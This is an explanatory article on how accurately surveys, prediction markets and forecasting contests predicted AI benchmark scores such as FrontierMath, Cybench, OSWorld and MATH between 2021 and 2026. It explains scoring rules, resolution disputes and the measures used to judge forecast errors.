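# How well forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores, 2024 to 2026

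## What does it mean to forecast a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasting a benchmark score means predicting the best score any system will have achieved by a given date. Researchers, forecasting platforms and hobbyists have collected such predictions regularly since 2021. People disagree sharply about how fast AI is improving, and benchmark scores are useful in that dispute because both sides can look them up afterwards.

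Deciding which benchmark score settles a forecast takes judgement. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. The best systems solved about 2% of them. At the end of that month AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened a survey about the coming year, which included a question about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was a prediction-market copy of that question, with the full rules attached. A system could use tools and supporting software, but it could submit only one answer per problem, as a mathematician would. Its computing could not cost more than the wages of a person who solved the problems equally well. If the problems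 had leaked into its training and raised its score, the organisers would adjust or exclude the score.

The wage rule became hard to apply within three weeks, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% but did not publish what the run had cost. In the comments on an earlier version of the Manifold market, the organisers guessed that o3 had spent $20 a problem to reach 8% and $10,000 a problem to reach 25%, and that people would need $200 and $1,000 a problem to reach the same scores. On a chart with logarithmic costs, the two lines cross near 16%, and above that score o3 costs more than people. The organisers then decided that a remark about o3's cost had probably referred to the whole test and not to each problem, so they lowered their estimates for o3 to $7 and $1,200 a problem. This revised guess raised the official starting point for 2025 from about 16% to 24%.

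The last step is resolution, which means deciding a question's answer under rules written in advance. Here the organisers settled on 40.7%, the best result in Epoch AI's own runs, or about 118 of the 290 problems that Epoch keeps private. Epoch reported a median forecast of 40%, meaning half of the respondents guessed higher and half lower. That looks almost exact, but the 24% came from OpenAI's testing and the 40.7% from Epoch's, which often gives lower scores. People argued over which should count.

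### The tests

FrontierMath is one of three exams that recur in these forecasts. Each problem has a single checkable answer, such as a number or a formula. The system may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. The current edition came out after errors were found in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates it to 12 June 2026. It has 295 problems in the three original tiers of difficulty and 43 in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025. The best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about an older model.

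GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, written to make the answers hard to find by searching the web. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing among the four options earns about 25%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has much harder questions in more than 100 subjects. Some are multiple choice and the rest have short, exact answers, and the score is again the percentage of correct answers.

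Other benchmarks test practical work. In SWE-bench Verified, the system receives a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood at the time, and edits the code. Graders then run tests that the system never sees. Some failed before the original programmers' fix and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened the older SWE-bench to select the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting the score because, despite this screening, it found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and because models could recite some of the original fixes from memory.

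LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests such as Codeforces. The system writes a program for each problem, which must pass hidden tests to count as a solution, and researchers report the share of problems solved at each level of difficulty. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions, in which contestants break into software to find a hidden string of text. The score is the share of tasks a system solves without hints. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and nearly 25 hours, depending on the task. OSWorld has 369 everyday jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. Computer science students scored 72.4%. OSWorld's maintainers keep editing it, and an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, so a forecast from 2024 and a result from December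 2025 concern somewhat different tests.

Two measures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, do not run from 0 to 100%. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, each with working code that the system must improve. METR scores the starting code at 0 and a strong engineer's solution at 1, then averages over the problems, so a system that beats the engineer scores above 1. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time). METR estimates it by timing people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, running the system on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon at the turn of 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

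### Attempts, tools and budget

A benchmark score measures a model together with the setup used to test it. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its task, lets it run code and returns the results, can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

Repeated attempts can also raise a score. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try. If it gets five independent tries and a grader keeps the best, it will solve about 83% of problems (1 − 0.7⁵). The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a system tends to fail on the same problems again. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, while all runs of all models up to then had together solved 17. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith,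 Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not accept o3's announced 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was a best-of-five result. Such a result is less relevant to real bug fixing, where a programmer can't retry against hidden tests.

A FrontierMath score can also depend on the computing budget, because Epoch limits how much text a model may read and write on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised this limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models kept reaching it. The change came seven weeks before the survey's deadline, and no forecaster could have known about it a year earlier.

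Nearly all the forecasts in this field are of the best score so far, meaning the highest eligible score up to a given date. That score can only rise or stay the same, so a forecast below the current record is certain to be wrong. One company's release in the final weeks can decide the answer. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) reported OpenAI's own figure for it on FrontierMath as 40.3%, a record. The best score is also probably partly luck when several systems score within the margin of error, which Epoch put at about three points either way for Gemini 3 Pro.

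A benchmark's record score can still fall when somebody corrects the test or disqualifies a result. It can also be higher than the forecasters and organizers know. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

### Who forecasts, and what they gain

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open to anyone, and respondents could skip any question. The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and 421 responses remained after filtering. About three quarters of the respondents reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The survey offered no money, only a possible place on a public leaderboard, where respondents appeared under a random label unless they chose to show their name.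 Open surveys like this are inexpensive and attract many respondents, but those respondents are self-selected. To produce a single forecast, the organisers took each person's median and then the median of those medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

In a recruited panel, the organisers choose whom to ask. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) has questioned its members in successive waves since June 2025. They include domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Panels can also be small, such as METR's (2025) pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which had 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.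 Panels typically pay members for their time, which attracts busy people who would not compete for a place on a leaderboard, but rewards participation more than accuracy.

Tournament organisers rank entrants over many questions and pay the best of them. Some entrants are now computer programs. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers who had entered forecasting programs in a contest in late 2025, 29 of whom won prizes. Prizes encourage effort, but how organisers divide them also affects the forecasts. If only the top few entrants win money, an entrant does better with a bold forecast that occasionally wins outright than with an honest one that reliably finishes in the upper middle. Paying in proportion to score removes most of this incentive.

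Prediction platforms keep questions open for months, and people can revise their forecasts as news arrives. On Metaculus, forecasters enter a probability distribution and gain a score and a reputation. Its copy of the FrontierMath question attracted only 22 people, whose latest combined estimate was 42.4%. Manifold is a market where traders mostly use play money, though one version of the FrontierMath market offered cash prizes. The market divides the possible results into bins and sells shares in each. At one point the bin from 50% to 65% stood at 21%, so a share cost 0.21 and would pay 1 if the result landed there. A trader who thought the true chance was 30% could expect to profit by buying. Badly chosen bins make the prices less informative. After o3, traders on the first Manifold market put 89% on its top bin, "30% - 100%", and Manifold opened a second market with finer divisions.

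Platforms also have to write resolution rules precise enough for strangers to trust. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question about Humanity's Last Exam, specifies the web page, the column and the hour at which staff will check the ranking, and breaks ties in favor of the model that reached the score first.

### Judging a forecast

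The plainest measure is the error in percentage points: a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7% is 0.7 points too low. Points can mislead near the ends of the scale, though. Going from 85% to 95% means eliminating two thirds of the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of them. Some analysts therefore convert scores to log odds, defined for a score *p* as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

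Suppose two forecasts are each ten points too low. The first was 50% and the result was 60%, so the log odds are 0 and 0.41, an error of 0.41. The second was 85% and the result was 95%, so the log odds are 1.73 and 2.94, an error of 1.21, about three times as large. But log odds treat 100% as infinitely far away, whereas a test with faulty questions may have a practical ceiling of 90%, and near that ceiling a small miss can look very large. Log odds make no sense for RE-Bench or the time horizon. For a time horizon, the natural measure is the ratio of forecast to result.

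A single number also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Many exercises therefore ask for an interval, usually an 80% credible interval, which the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the result. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it, and a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals do so about 80% of the time. One miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. When 15 people had answered the FrontierMath question on Metaculus, the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the eventual 40.7%, but even a well-calibrated range of that kind misses half the time. Many forecasts of the same event are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Epoch found that 76.5% of 132 intervals from the survey contained the FrontierMath result, which is close to 80%, but a different result in December could have fallen outside most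 of them. Measuring calibration therefore takes many separate questions. If 70% of the events a forecaster predicts happen, it takes more than 80 resolved questions for that rate to be two standard errors above 60%.

The Brier score, used for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.30 by saying 100%, and 0.25 by saying 50%. For a numerical result, the usual equivalent is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster placed on what happened, so higher is better. If one forecaster put 30% on the correct range and another put 10%, their scores are −1.20 and −2.30. The peer score on Metaculus is based on comparing forecasters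 on the same question in this way, so an easy question doesn't raise everyone's score.

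## How did forecasts made from 2021 to 2023 turn out?

The belief that forecasters expect too little from AI goes back largely to one contest. In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their medians. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, an average of about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

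Two of the four benchmarks test language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer without multiple-choice options. When MATH came out, the best model scored 6.9%, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams in 57 subjects. The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise what happens in short video clips. The last benchmark measures robustness. A system has to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

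### The first deadline

These were the forecasters' medians and the results on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score | Error in points | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | 1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | 0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | 0.18 |

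The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. The two vision results were near the edges of the forecast distributions, but within the range forecasters had thought possible. Of the four results, only the robustness score was below its forecast, and a miss of under four points in a single year is weak evidence that forecasters generally expect too much on such tests. Steinhardt's review a year later scored only MATH and MMLU.

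The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. Steinhardt put the previous record at about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high. The result at a single deadline is therefore a poor guide to the forecasters' judgement.

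The later deadlines are better evidence, because a one-day delay could not have changed their results much. In 2021, the contest's median forecasts for the best MATH score were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best score reached 69.6% by June 2023, and Metaculus accepted a score of 94.8% by the end of 2024. Since a record can only rise, the best score was at least 69.6% at the 2024 deadline and at least 94.8% at the 2025 deadline.

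| Deadline | 2021 median for MATH | Best score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 too low |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 too low |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least 39 too low |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 43 too low |

The figure for June 2024 depends on whether systems could use a calculator. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it write and run code. Someone who helped collect the dataset's human scores objected that the original contestants could not use calculators, and that a short program can solve some of the problems by trying every possible answer. If results obtained with code count, the 2024 forecast was at least 53 points too low.

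*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* gave a reason to expect slow progress. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial gains would need better methods. Minerva's results partly supported this. Its largest version had almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as a smaller one, but scored only 7 points higher. Having the model generate many solutions and then choosing the most common final answer added about 17 points. This works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones reach the same answer. These better methods arrived within a year and a half. There was a precedent for such fast progress on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

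### Were the forecasters simply bad?

The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted. The page also displayed the current record, and one entrant suspected that this led less informed forecasters to make lower predictions, closer to the record.

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI Digest's report on its survey, entered the contest and complained about the software, which limited the choice of distribution. Lifland judged afterwards that the MMLU result might have landed inside the 90% interval without that limit, but was fairly sure that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above the 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety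 used different software without that limit, and gave roughly a three in four chance that the 2026 record would be lower than the score Google reached in June 2022.

AI researchers do not seem to have predicted MATH scores better than the contest's entrants did. In 2021 Steinhardt wrote that the entrants' forecasts were higher than he would have expected, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even lower scores than he did. This evidence is weak, because it rests on one researcher's remarks and informal conversations, and nobody has found other researchers' predictions from that time.

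### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own public forecasts. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains the reasoning, which came from a one-hour meeting of his research group. The record score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would have reached 85% by June 2023. The group expected progress to slow to about 60% of that pace, which gave a forecast of 71%. Adding up the likely improvements to Minerva also gave about 71%. Steinhardt then raised his forecast to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%.

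For MMLU, Steinhardt started from two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model that combined their strengths would score about 74.2%. Steinhardt allowed for further progress and forecast 82%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, lower than that combined score, and Steinhardt said at the time that it looked too low.

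The results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU:

| Forecaster | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 5.5 too low | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 3.4 too high | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | 4.4 too high | about 82% | about 4 too low |
| Metaculus, last median | 76.3% | 6.7 too high | 86.6% | 0.2 too high |

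Hypermind's forecasters did much better on MATH than the year before and somewhat worse on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their distribution. The July 2022 forecasts by Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were within five points of the result on both tests, with errors in opposite directions on one test and the other. Both results also fell within Steinhardt's distribution, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

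The last medians come from Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. Forecasters deserve little credit for the near-perfect MMLU forecast, because GPT-4 had reached 86.4% before the deadline and they had probably already seen that score, which settled the question.

The apparent overestimate on MATH depends on a rule about training data. The score that counted came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper in which OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write out its solutions one step at a time. The paper also described a better way to choose among many attempted solutions, which raised the score by about 10 points, but that result did not count because the researchers had used prohibited training data. With those points included, every MATH forecast in the table would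 have been too low. Steinhardt was also the judge of unclear cases for a question he was forecasting, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy".

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, ahead of both the AI experts and the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, with Hypermind last. The ranking is weak evidence because it is based on two questions, Steinhardt was ranking himself, and the tournament's forecasts were not due until 2024. His explanation of why experts had improved is still plausible. He said the low expectations of 2021 had come from informal conversation, while the 2022 forecasts came from people who volunteered, wrote numbers down and had a small incentive to be right.

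Some of those people also had inside information. One entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the model's release. Anyone who answered with that knowledge would have looked like an unusually good forecaster.

### Forecasts that looked further ahead

In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's median forecasts for the contest's last two deadlines were 83% and then 88% for MATH, and 88% and then 93% for MMLU. The MATH forecast of 88% for June 2025 was at least 6.8 points too low, because the record had already reached 94.8% six months earlier. At that score, the best system made fewer than half as many mistakes as the crowd expected.

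The MMLU forecasts were closer. The record was already 86.4% a year before the 2024 deadline, so the crowd's 88% was at most 1.6 points too high. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the best models scored over 90% by January 2025, so the 93% forecast for June 2025 was at most three points too high. Either forecast could have been too low, but only by a few points, since the test has little room above 93%. The crowd also kept raising its MATH forecasts, and after the 2023 result its medians rose to 91.1% for June 2024 and 96.8% for June 2025.

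In a second Metaculus question on MATH, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best result by the start of 2025, and 76 people forecast it between December 2021 and the deadline. The final community forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%. OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024, so by the end the forecasters mostly had to judge whether anyone would beat it in the time left. Early forecasts would be a much better test of foresight, because the question opened six months before Minerva, when the record was still around 7%.

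### Were experts surprised in general?

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed this evidence on Planned Obsolescence. They concluded that language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023, but acknowledged that the researchers had improved by the second year. Their review relied mainly on MATH and MMLU. It described Hypermind's entrants as superforecasters, though the contest was apparently open to anyone.

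Cotra and Piper also used surveys in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would manage various tasks. The 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, with slower progress than expected in games and robotics and faster progress in language and programming. The 2022 answers were worse. Experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but Cotra and Piper judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Deciding whether AI has reached such a milestone takes more interpretation than reading a test score. Their review also quoted prominent researchers who said they had been astonished, which is even weaker evidence because people who had expected the progress had less reason to give interviews about it.

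Cotra expected the surprises to continue, mainly because forecasters seemed to be badly underestimating how much companies would spend on training. She asked researchers to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025 so that others could check them.

A 2023 study of Metaculus's AI forecasts, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cited a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions. That analysis had found weak, inconclusive signs that the crowd expected *more* progress than occurred. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* cited the same finding as a reason not to change one's mind too much over MATH and MMLU. The caution was reasonable at the time, but the 64 questions covered a wide mix of topics and the analysis predates both Minerva and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how well people forecast language models afterwards.

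The larger problem is that few forecasts had come due. Scores on the MATH and MMLU tests rose for many of the same reasons, so the misses on the two are not really independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still listed a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

The evidence that forecasters expect too little progress therefore comes from tests of language models. The strongest is from Hypermind's entrants, whose forecasts about a year ahead were 10 to 38 points too low in 2021 and 6 to 14 points too low in 2022. Their four-year forecasts for MATH missed by more than 40 points. Researchers who gave only informal opinions in 2021 probably expected even less. The evidence is much weaker for the Metaculus crowd and for Steinhardt once he wrote his forecasts down. Their year-ahead forecasts missed by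 less than five points and not always in the same direction, though the crowd's three-year forecast for MATH was still at least seven points too low. Forecasts of robustness to altered images provide no such evidence. If Cotra was right that more surprises were coming, forecasts of language-model scores made after 2023 should again be too low. If MATH is typical, the largest misses should be on tests where the best systems begin near zero.

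## How well did the AI Digest survey predict scores at the end of 2025?

AI Digest's survey is the best public test of whether forecasters still underestimated AI progress after 2023. Binksmith and colleagues opened it on 30 November 2024, during a debate over whether that progress was about to stall, and closed it on 20 January 2025. They asked people to predict the best score at the end of 2025 on each of five benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Between 345 and 380 people answered each of these questions. The remaining questions covered company revenue, public concern about AI, and OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were.

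Nobody seems to have run a comparable public survey about the end of 2024, so there is no way to tell whether the respondents did better than similar people would have done a year earlier. The Metaculus question on MATH had almost the same deadline, but it covered a single test and people could keep revising their forecasts until the end. Ajeya Cotra, who had asked researchers in 2023 to register forecasts, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had registered no clear predictions herself before this survey.

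### Who answered

The 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's own audience. Cotra and a few other well-known forecasters also published their answers, and some of their followers probably took part. Shortly before the deadline, Jonas_ (2025) posted *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about risks from AI, to ask for more entries.

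According to Epoch AI, only about 15% of respondents had more than five years' experience in AI. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to follow AI Digest, a larger sample does not correct for that slant. It only gives a more precise estimate of what AI Digest's followers think. The survey does not measure what AI researchers in general, superforecasters or the public expected. It is still useful for judging whether forecasts run too low. Its respondents were more likely than most people to expect fast progress, so if even they expected too little, a typical group would probably have missed by more.

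When people answered also mattered. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, and later forecasts were generally higher. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, ranked 413 respondents across all the questions, of whom 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, came 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents, who therefore made up a third of the ranking but only eight of the top 41. Waiting for more information evidently helped, though Cotra answered on 13 December and came third.

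### The results

The table gives the organisers' record for each test when the survey opened, the median forecast and the result. The last column converts each percentage error to log odds.

| Benchmark | Starting record | Median forecast | Result | Error | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | not applicable |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 0.55 |
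| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 0.03 |

Respondents correctly expected large gains on every test. Their median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Its average error on the four tests scored in percentages was about 10 points. Hypermind's entrants, who forecast about a year ahead in 2021, missed by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU.

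The four percentage tests rank in the same order whether the misses are measured in points or log odds, with Cybench the worst forecast and FrontierMath the best. The OSWorld miss was almost twice as large as the SWE-bench miss in points, but the two were nearly equal in log odds because SWE-bench scores were closer to 100%, where each point changes the log odds more. Respondents expected the best system to fail 12% of the SWE-bench tasks, but it failed 19.1%, about 60% more. They expected the best system to fail 40% of the OSWorld tasks, but it failed 27.4%, about a third fewer.

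This ranking of the misses also depends on a late correction. The organisers first settled the OSWorld question at 66.3%, then raised the figure to 72.6% after Epoch had published its analysis. At 66.3%, the median forecast would have been 6.3 points too low, or 0.27 in log odds, and the overestimate on SWE-bench would have been the second-largest miss on both scales. Epoch's conclusion that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks was reasonable at the time, but it now looks slightly generous because the median missed by more than 12 points on two of the five tests.

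The survey's smallest miss was on FrontierMath, where the best systems began near zero. If MATH had been typical, that miss would have been the largest. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because most respondents answered after o3 had reached about 24%, and the nearly exact median combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high.

SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the median forecast was clearly too high, because many respondents expected companies to push the score close to its limit. Some of the organisers made a similar mistake in AI 2027, their April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. They predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This does not independently confirm the survey result, because the scenario's readers and the survey's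 respondents came from much the same circles.

The same respondents put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, about half of the $30.4 billion it reached.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

To learn why the Cybench forecasts missed, Epoch read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written with their numbers. Many of these respondents had not extrapolated from earlier scores but argued that the hacking tasks were hard, without explaining how that led to their number. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that a model could help attackers and would bring the company more scrutiny. Most respondents gave no explanation, so it is unknown how common either argument was overall.

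Respondents could have spotted a weakness in the argument about secrecy. The question concerned the best score of any system, so one company willing to publish its score was enough to raise it. Anthropic publicised that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench tasks when it had ten attempts at each. But the respondents had a point about other companies. By May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, and OpenAI was reporting results on its own hacking tasks instead. On the professional-level tasks, o1 had scored 23%, o3 58% and Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, 70%. Anyone who saw those figures could have guessed that Cybench scores were about to jump, but OpenAI released Deep Research after the survey closed.

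Respondents also started from an outdated record of 35%, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December 2024 with a month of the survey left, reported that o1 had solved 45% of the tasks in a US government test.

The outdated figure probably explains no more than half of the miss. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which added to 45% gives 72%, still 10 points below the result. Adding the same gain in log odds gives about 71%. The outdated figure may explain even less, because these calculations assume that everyone reasoned upwards from the starting record, and some respondents may simply have thought the tasks were hard.

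It isn't clear that o1 was much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a technical report from the US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the American testers ran each model ten times on each of the 40 tasks. The scores of 45% for o1 and 35% for Claude count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once, so o1 solved 18 tasks and Claude 14. Averaged over single attempts, o1 scored 34.5% and Claude 29.8%, each with a standard error of about 7 points, so o1's small lead could have been luck. The ten-attempt scores are better evidence of a real difference, because o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did.

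The 82% result is also slightly uncertain, but not by enough to make the forecast accurate. Cotra explained that it came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. The organisers had tied the question to the original 40 tasks, but Anthropic had not set up one of them. If Claude had attempted it, its score would have been 80% or 82.5%.

Models saturated Cybench soon after the deadline. According to *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 89% of its tries at a 35-task subset, with 30 tries per task. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved every task on every try. These scores suggest that few tasks were faulty, at least in that subset, and that models could score close to 100% on the test. Log odds are therefore a fair scale for the Cybench error, which is the largest in the table on either measure.

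### OSWorld, a test that kept changing

The size of the OSWorld miss is uncertain because the benchmark's maintainers updated its tasks in July 2025. By the time of Epoch's analysis, they had also updated a further 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of the tasks relied on live web information, so a website redesign could make them easier or harder. Repairing a broken task probably raises scores without any improvement in the AI systems, so some of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% may come from repairs. Only rerunning the 2024 systems on the current tasks would show how much.

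Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so the survey's median forecast of 60% implied that AI would close about three quarters of its gap with them. The final score of 72.6% appears to close the gap completely, but it comes from a newer version of the test, so the 0.2-point difference means little.

The test's name also causes confusion, because the revised version is called OSWorld-Verified but people often shorten this to OSWorld. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected every mention of "OSWorld" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 to "OSWorld-Verified". *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post comparing that scenario with events, used scores on the revised test to judge a forecast about the original. When a reader pointed this out, the writer acknowledged it but argued that the two were interchangeable for that purpose. Treating them as interchangeable may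 be good enough for judging whether a scenario is roughly on schedule, but it is less satisfactory for judging whether a forecast missed by 6 points or by 12.

The rules also gave teams a wide choice in what a system could see and do, so a team that found a better format could raise the record without a better model. Some systems work only from screenshots, while others also receive a text description of the buttons and menus. The record of 24.5% in the survey materials belonged to a system that labeled the clickable items in its screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 22% using only plain screenshots.

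Respondents disagreed about OSWorld mainly because they disagreed about what made it hard. Those who forecast high scores saw an engineering problem that more time and effort would solve. Those who forecast low scores thought the tasks depended on understanding images, a weakness of language models. Epoch considered the second argument overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld by typing commands without looking at the screen. Probably few respondents knew this when forecasting.

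### Was the RE-Bench forecast really so accurate?

The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, close to the official result of 1.13. But the organisers had specified the average over all seven tasks, and the 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's researchers left out two of the test's seven tasks, both of which require internet access. On the other five, they estimated what the model would achieve with 16 attempts of two hours each, usually by taking the best attempt. For one task, they used the average because the model could not see its own score and so could not have known which attempt to submit. The score on all seven tasks could have been higher or lower than the score on these five.

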